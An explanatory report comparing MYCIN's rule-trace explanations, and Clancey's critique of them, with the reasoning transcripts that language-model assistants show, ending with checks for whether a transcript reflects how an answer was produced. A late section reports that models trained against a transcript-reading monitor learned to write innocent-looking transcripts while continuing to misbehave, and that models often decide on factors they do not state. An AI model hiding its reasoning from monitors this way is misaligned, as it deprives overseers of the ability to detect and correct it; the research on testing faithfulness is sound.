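# Do the reasoning transcripts that language models show users repeat the failure of rule-trace explanations?

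## Rule traces in MYCIN and reasoning transcripts in language models

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s as a computer program to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, written as explicit rules, to a particular case. A physician could type a short command to ask why MYCIN was asking a question or how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would respond with a rule trace, a printout of the rules involved.

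Assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, now offer something that looks similar. Before answering a hard question, the model writes a passage of reasoning, called a reasoning transcript or chain of thought. Many products show users this passage or a shortened version.

A flaw in rule traces came to light only after some years, when Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports that the rules left out both the plan behind the order of the steps and the reasons each rule was right. Whether reasoning transcripts have the same gaps depends partly on how they are produced, which is very different from how rule traces are produced.

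### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Physicians often have to treat an infection before they know what is causing it. A blood sample may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but identifying the organism takes 24 to 48 hours or more (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975, *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*). Physicians using MYCIN answered questions about the patient and the early laboratory findings, and the program then listed the likely organisms and recommended drugs against them. The sample consultation in the paper has 48 numbered questions.

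MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Each rule paired a list of conditions, called the premise, with a conclusion. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives an example: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*.

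The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true) that the specialist who supplied the rule attached to it. Certainty factors resemble probabilities, but they follow their own arithmetic. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through a rule with three conditions, which the program holds to be true with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The premise takes the lowest of the three, 0.6. The rule's own certainty factor is 0.8, so the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition scores 0.2 or less, the program treats it as false and the rule fails. When a second rule supports the same conclusion, the program combines the two values X and Y as

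$$Z = X + Y(1 - X).$$

A second rule worth 0.3 would therefore raise 0.48 to about 0.64. Further support always raises the total, but by less and less as the total nears 1.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal to the rules that could settle it. Every consultation began with one "goal rule", which was, in effect, to list the drugs that might work and pick the best if some organism required treatment. To test whether an organism required treatment, the program retrieved the rules that could settle that question. Their conditions raised new goals, such as whether the organism was causing significant disease, and the program retrieved rules for those in turn. If the rules could not supply a value, it asked the physician. For laboratory results, it asked first and inferred only if the physician did not know.

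This search was unusually thorough. If a rule contained the condition that the organism is *E. coli*, the program would try to determine the organism's identity in general, using every relevant rule unless one established the identity with certainty. Davis and colleagues thought this suited medicine, where a careful practitioner weighs all the evidence for and against. It also kept questions on one topic together.

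As it went, the program built a record called the history tree. Each node is a goal, and it stores the question put to the physician or the rules tried, whether each rule succeeded and, for a failure, what stopped it. When a rule's condition opened a new goal, the program attached a new node beneath the one holding that rule. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of such a tree. One branch of it, simplified, looks like this:

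```
Goal: identity of ORGANISM-1                (Rule 003)
   Goal: category of ORGANISM-1             (Rule 037)
      Goal: hospital-acquired infection?    (question 15)
```

### What WHY and HOW do

The explanation commands grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the project, Shortliffe had added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in LISP, the programming language the team used for MYCIN. At their weekly meetings, the researchers saw that an English version would be somewhat useful to physicians too, and they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, added HOW, and built the history tree that both commands rely on.

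Scott and colleagues show the commands at work in a consultation that has reached question 15, whether the patient's illness with ORGANISM-1 is a hospital-acquired infection. The physician types WHY instead of answering. The program then does the following:

1. It settles what "why" means. The word could be asking several things, and the program handles only one of them: why is it important to find this out? It prints that expanded question so that the physician can see how it has taken the command.
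2. It looks up which rule raised the current goal, and what that rule draws a conclusion about. Here the rule is 037 and the conclusion concerns the organism's category.
3. It prints the higher goal, saying that the answer will help to determine the category of ORGANISM-1.
4. It sorts the conditions of Rule 037 into those already established and those still open. The organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The open condition is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.
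5. It prints what would follow if the open condition held, with the relevant conclusion first. There would be evidence of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family that includes *E. coli*, and also weak evidence of 0.1 for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

A second WHY moves one level up the tree. The program explains that the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to work out the organism's identity. The rule requires that the culture come from a normally sterile source, which the program has already established, and that the organism match members of the category on certain properties. If both conditions hold, the rule gives evidence of 0.9 for each matching member.

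HOW goes the other way, from a conclusion to its support. Each line of the printout is numbered, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program concluded that the organism is facultative. The program cites Rule 027, which gave a certainty of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. For HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and refers to question 11. Any line of questioning that goes down far enough ends in something the physician typed or a rule that a specialist wrote.

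After the consultation, users could ask the program questions in ordinary English. One user asks why it ruled out *Streptococcus*. To answer, the program looks up the rules that could have concluded *Streptococcus*, finds only Rule 033, and checks what happened to it. Rule 033 requires a spherical organism, and this one was already known to be a rod, so the program never tried the rule. The program can explain why it did not reach a conclusion only because it recorded its failures as well as its successes.

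Davis also gave users some control over detail. In *Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter on this work, he measures the size of each step in the chain as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A step that is true by definition has a certainty factor of 1 and so a size of zero, and less certain steps are larger. The program scales the total distance from the current question to the topmost goal to 10, so a physician who types WHY 4 gets four-tenths of that distance in one reply. In Davis's example, this compresses three steps into one sentence. He admitted that the measure had no formal justification and ignored what the user already knew, and he valued it mainly as a way to adjust the level of detail.

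His first design criterion was accuracy, ahead of comprehensibility. He describes the temptation to "dress things up just a bit", which he resisted because programmers also needed the traces to find faults. The traces of the rules were as exact as the team could make them, but they did not cover everything the program did. Much of the final choice of drugs ran in ordinary LISP code outside the rules, which the WHY and HOW commands could not explain. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a start-up routine that also worked differently, and a user who explored it with the commands could uncover some perplexing operations.

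### How a language model comes to write its reasoning

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function, and contains no rules of this kind. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set by training the network to predict text. It predicts one token at a time, which may be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce everything an assistant writes.

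*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the process as

$$\pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where *h* is the text so far, *a* is the next token (or a larger step, such as a call to a calculator), θ stands for the parameters, and *t* counts the steps. The probability of each new token depends on all the text before it, including text that the model itself has just produced.

Writing something before the answer can improve the answer because the network performs only a limited amount of calculation for each token. If it has to give 17 × 24 immediately, it must get the result within that limit. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, both results become part of its input, and it only has to add them. Extra tokens also leave room to try a second approach or correct a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that long reasoning helps when it breaks the problem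 into parts and keeps each part correct, but warns that it can equally well contain fabrications.

Users of earlier models could get this effect by asking for step-by-step working. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write such working before it answers. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rewards some of the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely.

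*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes the common training method, in which developers give a model problems with automatically checkable answers and reward only the final answer. A rambling transcript that ends in the right number receives the same reward as a clear one, and so does a transcript with two errors that cancel out. Because a single reward at the end covers hundreds or thousands of tokens, it does not directly show which sentences helped.

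The same paper distinguishes two properties of a transcript. A transcript is causally important if the answer depends on it, and verifiable if its steps are explicit enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. A model could write checkable steps that don't affect its answer, or depend heavily on notes too vague for anyone else to follow. Rewarding the right answer does not ensure either property. The paper also reports that adding both properties to the reward improved them without reducing accuracy, so the neglect of readable reasoning is a training choice rather than a fixed feature of the technology.

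Developers can also get rewards from a reward model, a second network that scores a model's output, often after training on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) found almost no relation between the scores of three reward models and the legibility of transcripts, meaning how useful a transcript is to another, weaker model. On 1,761 problems that all twelve of the transcript-writing models had answered correctly, the rank correlations were between −0.09 and +0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement. This result gives no reason to think that the scores push transcripts towards being easier to follow, although usefulness to a weaker model is only a stand-in for readability to a person.

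### Three kinds of text that users see

The "reasoning" that a product displays for a model may be any of three things, and companies differ in which they show. Suppose someone asks which pack costs less per pen, three pens for £4.50 or five for £7.25. The examples in the table are invented.

| Text | How it comes about | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | The model generates it before the answer, and the user sees it unaltered | "Three for 4.50, so 1.50 each. Five for 7.25, that's 1.55. No, 5 × 1.55 is 7.75. So 1.45. Five-pack." |
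| Transcript summary | A model shortens and rewrites the raw transcript for display | "Worked out the price per pen in each pack and compared the two." |
| After-the-fact explanation | The model writes it once the answer exists | "The five-pack is better value because each pen costs £1.45 instead of £1.50." |

The raw transcript is the least polished of these, but it is the only one that shows the model getting the second price wrong and then correcting it. The summary is true but omits the mistake. The after-the-fact explanation gives the best reason for choosing the five-pack, which is all that someone buying pens needs. It is much weaker as evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model could have written the same sentence after a lucky guess.

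MYCIN also answered questions after a consultation was over, as with *Streptococcus*, but it took its answers from the history tree. A language model asked "why" after it has answered generates new text, as it would for any other question. Its input is the conversation so far, which may or may not include its reasoning transcript.

### Reading off rules and generating text

As van Melle explains, the body of each rule in MYCIN was LISP code. The program ran this code to apply the rule, and translated the same code into English, by filling in fixed phrases, to explain it. The explanation could be clumsy, but it could not include a condition that was not in the rule.

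Rule 037 shows the benefit of translating explanations directly from the code. In Shortliffe's 1976 account, the rule concerns an aerobic organism and does not mention hospitals. By the time of the consultation that Scott and colleagues print, it concerned a facultative organism and checked where the patient caught the infection. Whoever revised the rule had no separate explanation to update, because the translator worked from the current code. Printing the rule also had no effect on the advice, so a physician who never typed WHY got the same recommendation as one who typed it at every question.

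A reasoning transcript differs from a MYCIN trace on both points. The model produces the transcript by the same next-token prediction that produces the answer, so the transcript is output of the network's calculation rather than a translation of it. Once written, it also becomes part of the text on which the model conditions everything that follows. Deleting a line from the transcript before the model has answered may therefore change the answer, whereas deleting a line from a MYCIN printout doesn't change the diagnosis.

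A transcript can therefore help produce an answer, which a rule trace never did, and still be a poor record of how the model reached it. When MYCIN printed that it had established the organism's shape, the history tree held the rule or the physician's reply that had established it. But a statement in a transcript that the model has double-checked its arithmetic is more generated text, and it takes an experiment to find out whether anything like a check took place.

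## What rule traces failed to explain, and six checks drawn from it

William Clancey joined the MYCIN team in January 1975. For his thesis project, he and Bruce Buchanan, who directed the research, chose a program that would tutor students using MYCIN's rules. The program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the developers' book on MYCIN, reports that their assumption that knowledge good enough to solve cases would also be good enough for tutoring "turned out to be false". Teaching from the rules had seemed safe because specialists had supplied them, they solved hard cases, and MYCIN could already print them in English.

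### A tutor that rejected a reasonable answer

*Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes a GUIDON session as a case discussion. The student read a short description of a patient, asked for further facts, and proposed organisms that might be causing the infection. MYCIN had already solved the case, so GUIDON could compare the student's questions and guesses with the rules MYCIN had used. A separate set of about 200 tutoring rules determined when to give a hint, ask a quiz question, or change the topic.

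*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes an exchange that changed Clancey's view of the whole project. A student proposed *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. But MYCIN had a rule linking ages between 15 and 55 to *Neisseria*, so the student's reason was a good one by MYCIN's rules.

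MYCIN had not yet established all of the rule's other conditions, so the rule could not yet apply, and GUIDON did not count the age as evidence. A physician reading the rule would see that the age is the evidence and the other conditions describe the setting, but the rule does not mark that difference.

The wording of a condition does not show why it is in the rule either. Another MYCIN rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic, and concludes that pneumococcus may be the cause. The age condition has no medical link to pneumococcus. The rule's author added it to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. A different rule uses age as evidence, but the two conditions look the same in a printout.

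In another session, after the type of infection had become clear, GUIDON did accept age as a reason to suspect *Neisseria*, although other evidence counted against it. A student who saw both replies could not have known that the difference depended on how far MYCIN's search had progressed.

### Rule 543 taken apart

Clancey re-examined MYCIN's rules to find out what was missing and published the results in 1983. His main example, Rule 543, applies when the infection is bacterial meningitis, the laboratory has not identified the organism directly, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, drugs that reduce inflammation but weaken the immune system. In that case, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

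A physician could reach this rule by typing WHY three times. In the consultation that Clancey prints, the program has asked whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. The replies run as follows:

1. The answer will help to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. If the patient is not a compromised host, then the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed (Rule 343).
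2. That matters for determining whether the patient has received corticosteroids. If the patient is not immunosuppressed, then the patient has definitely not received them (Rule 395).
3. That matters for determining which organisms are causing the infection, by Rule 543.

Every line is correct, and the physician can now see how the question connects to the diagnosis, but the first two rules are still puzzling. Steroids suppress the immune system, but the program uses Rule 395 to infer the absence of steroids from the absence of suppression. This inference is valid and useful because a single "no" to a general question spares the physician several specific ones. The printout presents this shortcut in the same form as medical knowledge.

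Clancey describes three kinds of knowledge that would make sense of Rule 543. MYCIN's rules contain none of them in a form that the program could explain.

Strategy is the plan for which goals and hypotheses the program takes up, and in what order. For Rule 543, the plan is to look for anything that widens the range of possible causes before settling on the usual ones. Clancey stresses that this plan mentions no disease or drug. A physician could follow it for a different illness.

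Structure is the set of categories that connects such a general plan to particular rules. For example, taking steroids is one of several ways of becoming a compromised host, and *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Pseudomonas* are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. An instruction to consider unusual causes leads to Rule 543 only if these classifications are written down, and MYCIN's knowledge base did not include a statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

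Clancey uses "support" for what this report calls justification, the reason the rule is correct. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. The three organisms in the rule's conclusion belong to that group or behave like it.

With all three, a teacher could explain the question about a compromised host in a few sentences: "This looks like bacterial meningitis. Before we settle on the common causes, we should check whether the patient's defences are down, because bacteria that are usually harmless could then be responsible. Steroids, for example, lower those defences." This made-up explanation is shorter than the three WHY replies and would be far more useful to a student.

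### Why one question came before another

A physician using MYCIN might reasonably want to know why the program asked about alcoholism before steroids. Two things determined that order, and each failed as an explanation for a different reason.

A rule's author chose the order of its conditions, usually for a reason. Rule 543 has the program establish that the infection is meningitis before it tests whether the meningitis is bacterial. The goal rule that began every consultation has the program gather information about cultures, then consider the organisms growing in them, and then consider organisms that circumstantial evidence suggests might be present. Clancey points out that such a rule works more like a procedure than a list of conditions that must all be true. Reordering the conditions would change how the consultation went, even though the rule's logical meaning would stay the same.

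Clancey traced the goals through the whole rule set to work out the plan built into it. The program established whether there was an infection and what type it was, then whether any cultures were contaminated, whether the growth in the others was significant, and which organism it was. It then moved on to meningitis, checking first whether it was bacterial and then for specific bacteria. This plan moves sensibly from the general to the particular, but Clancey had to draw a diagram of the rules to find it, and the program could not have described it.

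The order of the rules themselves had no purpose. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them by number, and the numbers followed the order in which the team had entered them. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), an earlier version of the 1983 article, calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". The rule about alcoholism came up before the rule about steroids only because it was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543.

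One consultation shows the effect clearly. Its questions 31 to 39 cover surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, hospital-acquired infection, epiglottitis, ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen both relate to pneumococcus, but they are separated by three questions that Clancey traces to a different bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*. A physician who suspected pneumococcus would normally finish asking about it before moving on.

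So a better explanation program could have reported the plan behind the order of the conditions if someone had written that plan down, but it could not have given a good reason for the order of the rules, because there wasn't one. Clancey therefore began rebuilding the knowledge base as a new program, NEOMYCIN, with an explicit plan.

Davis had already provided a way to control the order with meta-rules, which are rules about other rules. One meta-rule, for pelvic abscesses, has the program try rules that mention *Enterobacteriaceae* before rules that mention gram-positive rods. Clancey objected that this repeats the original fault in the meta-rules. The meta-rule does not state the principle behind it, which is to consider common causes first. A student who read the printout would learn the order for one disease but would have to guess the reason for it.

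None of this hurt MYCIN's performance. The program tried every relevant rule anyway, and *Major Lessons from This Work* describes its line of reasoning as logically equivalent to what other search orders would have produced. The developers therefore could not tell from its good performance that the explanations lacked a plan.

### Why a rule was right

Clancey's best-known example is a rule that the program should not prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight. In April 1975, a few months after joining the project, he wrote an essay asking why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

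The missing steps are these:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth, by a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The physician should therefore avoid the drug.

The second step is chemical, and the fourth is a social judgement because it depends on people not wanting dark teeth. The rule joins the first step directly to the last, so a rule trace, which can print only what the rule contains, omits the steps in between.

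The difference matters most in unusual cases. Suppose that a six-year-old has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only drug available. A physician who knows the reason for the rule can judge that stained teeth are better than death and deliberately break it. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether the harm it prevents is stained teeth or something fatal.

Knowing the mechanism also helps when the rules don't cover a case. Clancey mentions a meningitis outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had not been there, but unusual winds had blown the organisms to the coast. A physician who understood how the infection spread could explain these cases, while a program that linked the disease only to travel could not.

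Not every rule needs such a long defence. Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules by what makes them correct:

- Some identify an organism by its known properties.
- Some follow from a definition. A drug that the gut absorbs poorly has not been adequately administered by mouth.
- Some rest on common knowledge, such as the fact that male patients are not pregnant.
- Some rest on a causal process.

For most of these, simply stating the property, definition or fact is explanation enough. The causal rules are the ones that need more.

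*Major Lessons from This Work* explains that each certainty factor printed with the rules combined how likely an organism was with how risky it would be to leave it untreated, and suggests that "importance" would be a better name for what the number measured. A physician who saw 0.4 beside *E. coli* could not tell whether it was fairly likely, or unlikely but dangerous to miss.

The developers did write down some justifications. Rule 578, which links serious burns to *Pseudomonas*, came with a paragraph on how bacteria colonise a burn over the first five days and a reference to a medical article. GUIDON could display such text but not interpret it, and nothing checked that the text still matched the rule.

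Clancey also tried a more systematic approach with MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. He described bacterial infection as a standard sequence in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies there and produces symptoms. A small program then explained each rule by printing the steps that its conditions made possible. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and that it weakens the patient's defences. Readers had to supply the rest themselves, for instance that pneumococcus normally lives in the throat and can travel in the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

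### Limits of the criticism

Davis had already written in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to handle other meanings of "why", and he specifically mentioned the missing justifications and planning knowledge. Clancey's contribution was to locate these gaps in particular rules and show how they affected a learner.

The physicians had a similar gap. When Clancey and his colleagues asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. An experienced physician who avoids tetracycline for a child probably does not think about chelation, because the steps that justify the rule are the same every time and there is no need to go through them.

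This complicates the complaint that rule traces left out the justification, because even a perfect record of how the physician reached the decision might leave it out. How a decision was reached and what justifies it are separate questions, and an explanation can answer one well and the other badly.

A justification can even be wrong and still be helpful. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, and they remembered this because bacteria "eat" glucose. Clancey notes that biological research had discredited this explanation. It still helped students remember a useful diagnostic sign, but their satisfaction with it was not evidence that it was true.

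Adding detail has no natural stopping point either. Someone who hears about chelation can ask which ions take part, and a few more questions lead to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey later wrote of the "bottomless pit" of support explanations. Where to stop depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do. Most people are content to hear that tetracycline stains children's teeth, because they already accept that as a reason to avoid a drug.

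Often the most helpful step is towards something more general. One MYCIN rule goes straight from a white blood cell count below 2.5 units to three species of bacteria. Clancey fills it in like this:

```
low white cell count
  → leukopenia (a shortage of white blood cells)
  → immunosuppression
  → compromised host
  → infection by bacteria already in the body
  → gram-negative rods
  → E. coli, Pseudomonas, Klebsiella
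```

The chain goes from the specific case to a familiar general idea, that weak defences let resident bacteria cause infection, and then to the three species. It leaves out how white cells work. Similarly, a MYCIN rule about protein in the spinal fluid contained a table with five ranges of values and up to four certainty factors for each, but the expert who explained it left out most of the numbers. He said, roughly, that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis, which was much easier to use.

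Clancey (1993) revisited the main article ten years later in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. He thought the distinction between strategy, structure and support had held up, but he had changed his mind about justifications. He had treated a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called it a design rationale, an account of why people wrote the rule as they did, and in particular of what had gone wrong with the previous version. People can produce any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change, so no single chain of reasons proves it right.

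The tetracycline rule supports his point. The age limit is eight in his 1983 article and seven in his papers of 1986 and 1993. Chelation explains why there should be a limit in childhood, but not the exact age. To learn why the authors chose a particular age, a reader would need to know what evidence they had and how cautious they meant to be.

Clancey also regretted treating the program as an expert that passed on its knowledge. He had not considered explanation as a kind of negotiation, an idea that Moore and Swartout later built into a program. If he could start again, he would show students what MYCIN could do and then challenge them to find cases it could not handle. They would learn where its rules stopped working, which they could not learn from a printout of a successful consultation.

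### The same problem in another program

William Swartout had come to a similar conclusion at MIT while working on a program that advised physicians on the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis is hard to prescribe because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes how the program translated its code, and a record of the steps it had run, into English.

When the program asked for the patient's calcium level, the physician could type "why?". The program replied that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check for sensitivities, and that it was now checking for sensitivity due to calcium. Another command showed that a level above 10 would set a reduction factor to 0.75. All of this was true, but it didn't explain why calcium mattered medically. High calcium and digitalis both make parts of the heart more likely to override its normal pacemaker, so together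 they can cause a dangerous rhythm.

Swartout compares such a program to a cook who bakes a good cake by following a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers knew the reasons for the program's steps but left them out because it could run without them. He had made this diagnosis in his thesis, *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), two years before Clancey's article was published in its final form.

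He also found that an exact record could hide the information a physician needed. When a patient had myxedema, a result of an underactive thyroid, the program reported four operations. Three added the condition to internal lists or removed it from one. The fourth set the "factor of reduction" to 0.67, which was the only sign that the program was about to cut the dose by a third.

The two men's findings were not fully independent, since Swartout's 1983 paper cites the work on GUIDON. But the digitalis program consisted of step-by-step procedures, while MYCIN used if-then rules and searched backwards from a goal. Finding the same gap in both suggests that it came from translating working code into English rather than from anything peculiar to rules.

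In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the digitalis program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how the program calculated something, which a trace could have shown. Others asked why an action was sensible. Still others did not understand the program's questions. One user had a patient whose kidney function was poor but steady, and did not know whether to describe it as "stable". An account of the program's reasoning would not have helped this user. Swartout taped these sessions but did not analyse them formally.

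### How good the evidence is

Most of this evidence comes from people who built the programs and described what went wrong. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes the MYCIN experiments as far less carefully planned than clinical trials. Neither Clancey nor Swartout reports comparing users who received justifications with users who did not.

Some of the claims are easy to check. Anyone can read Rule 543 and see that it contains no reason, or compare the order of the questions with the rule numbers. The rebuilding of the rules for NEOMYCIN also supports them, since it took many hours of consultation with the original authors to recover what the clauses were for. The evidence is much weaker on how the gaps affected users. It does not show how many more cases a student would have solved with better explanations, or whether a practising physician needed them at all. GUIDON was for learners,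 and an infectious-disease specialist could have supplied most of the missing reasons from memory.

Rule traces were still accurate and useful for finding faults. After more than thirty pages of criticism, Clancey credits the simple rule format with letting the team build and test MYCIN quickly, and with putting medical knowledge in a form that people could examine and improve. He could find the gaps himself only because he could read the rules.

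### Six checks

The failure of rule traces suggests six checks for any text that a program offers as an explanation. The checks for strategy and justification come directly from Clancey's analysis. Structure does not need a separate check, because readers encounter it in answers about the plan or the reasons. The record check covers what rule traces did best. The other three checks concern the reader, and the evidence for them from the 1980s is uneven.

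The developers complained often about length. A typical MYCIN consultation involved 50 or 60 questions. About a fifth of the 450 rules contributed to the conclusions in a typical case, and many goals had too many rules to discuss with a student. Clancey found that GUIDON's dialogues became tedious unless the program was selective. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, Southwick (1991) adds that housekeeping rules cluttered the traces and that a stream of apparently unrelated questions often overwhelmed users. None of these sources reports how much of a trace people read or at what length they stopped following it.

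There is even less evidence on whether rule traces helped users judge advice. The MYCIN team assumed that physicians would not accept advice from a program they could not question, but being willing to accept advice is different from being able to spot bad advice. Southwick lists persuading the user among the purposes of an explanation, but warns that an explanation can leave people happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He proposed testing whether the user could act on the conclusion or reject it. This is a good test, but he cites no experiment that applied it to rule traces.

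MYCIN's commands allowed more dialogue than a fixed printout would. But MYCIN gave a student and a specialist the same reply, and it could not rephrase or justify a rule.

| Check | Question | Result for rule traces |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Is it a record of what produced the answer? | Yes, for the rules. The program printed the rules it had run, but the traces did not cover code outside them. |
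| Strategy | Does it show the plan behind the steps? | No. The plan was hidden in the order of the conditions, and the order of the rules had no plan behind it. |
| Length | Can the reader cope with its length? | Doubtful. Developers reported tedium and clutter, but the evidence is thin and includes no measurements of readers. |
| Judgement | Does it help the reader to judge whether the answer is right? | Unknown. Programmers used traces to find faults, but the sources report no test of whether physicians could use them to catch wrong advice. |
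| Dialogue | Can the reader ask a different question? | Partly. WHY, HOW and some questions in English worked, but only for answers that the program could draw from its rules and records. |
| Justification | Does it give the reason why a step is right? | No. The reasons were missing from the rules, apart from some stored text that the program could display but not use. |

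## Check whether the text shows how the answer was produced

When a physician typed WHY, MYCIN printed the rules it was running, so the physician knew where the reply came from. Someone who opens an assistant's "thinking" panel can't assume this, because the panel may show either the raw transcript or a summary written by a second model. The first step is to find out which it shows. If the raw transcript is available, the second step is to test whether it shows what produced the answer.

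### Which text is on screen

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and hid the raw transcripts from the start. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons. OpenAI wanted to be able to search the transcripts for signs that a model was manipulating the user, for example, and argued that this would work only if training did not push the transcripts towards acceptable wording. Without that training, the transcripts might contain things OpenAI did not want users to see, so it showed them a model-written summary.

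The Chinese company DeepSeek instead displayed the whole transcript of its R1 model. A February news report, *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini models thought process* (2025), contrasts the two approaches and describes OpenAI's earlier summaries as "at times erroneous". DeepSeek also lets anyone download R1, and people who run it themselves can edit the transcript as well as read it.

Anthropic has changed its practice twice. In February 2025 it showed the raw transcript of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a research preview. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) argued that this would help users understand and check answers, but doubted that the transcript was a true record, because the company's results so far suggested that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss". Anthropic also worried that people might use the transcripts to find ways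 around the safeguards, and that models might learn in training to keep some things out of a transcript that others would read.

Later in 2025, with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic began sending developers a summary whose first few lines were more detailed, according to its *Extended thinking*. By November 2026, no setting returned the raw transcript, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. A different model writes the summary, and from Claude 5 onwards developers receive no reasoning text unless they ask for it. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summaries, and leaving them out lets the answer start sooner. Developers also receive the full transcript, but it is encrypted, so they cannot read it. Their software passes it back to continue the conversation.

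Google also returns only summaries, and only to developers who switch them on. It recommends studying them when a response is disappointing, to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion". This advice relies on the summary being accurate.

| Company | Reasoning text that people can see | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Transcript summary on request, nothing by default on recent models | November 2026 |
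| Google | Transcript summary on request, for models up to Gemini 3.8 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Transcript summary for o1, a fuller version for o3-mini | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Raw transcript for R1 | February 2025 |

The last two entries are old, and displays can change with each new model, so users of newer OpenAI and DeepSeek models should check the current documentation. The Claude and Gemini settings are for developers, who decide what their own products display.

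Some evidence supports OpenAI's argument that hiding a transcript can protect it as a record. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the transcripts. The models learned to write innocent-looking transcripts while continuing to misbehave. A company that publishes transcripts has a motive to make them presentable, and training models to do this may make the transcripts less truthful.

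### What a summary can lose

A summary has to leave things out, and it can easily leave out what the record check needs. The summary in the pens example dropped a corrected mistake. A more serious case, also invented, might start from a raw transcript like this:

> "The car makes a grinding noise in third gear. I'd have said it was the clutch, but the user is sure it's the gearbox and they know the car, so I'll go with the gearbox."

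A summary might read, "Considered the symptoms and identified the gearbox as the likely cause." This is accurate, but it leaves out that the user's own opinion settled the diagnosis. A summary can also leave out doubts and abandoned attempts, which makes the search look more direct than it was.

Like rule traces, Anthropic's summaries cannot affect the answer, because the reasoning model never receives them. But unlike MYCIN's translator, the language model that writes the summaries can drop or distort anything. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas but gives no figures. Outsiders can't measure the loss because they have no raw transcripts to compare with the summaries.

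### Planting a hint

Even the raw transcript needs testing. Nobody can compare it line by line with the network's calculation, as the MYCIN team could compare a printout with the history tree. Researchers instead change one thing and see what else changes. The most common version uses a hint:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B".
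3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the transcript mentions the hint.

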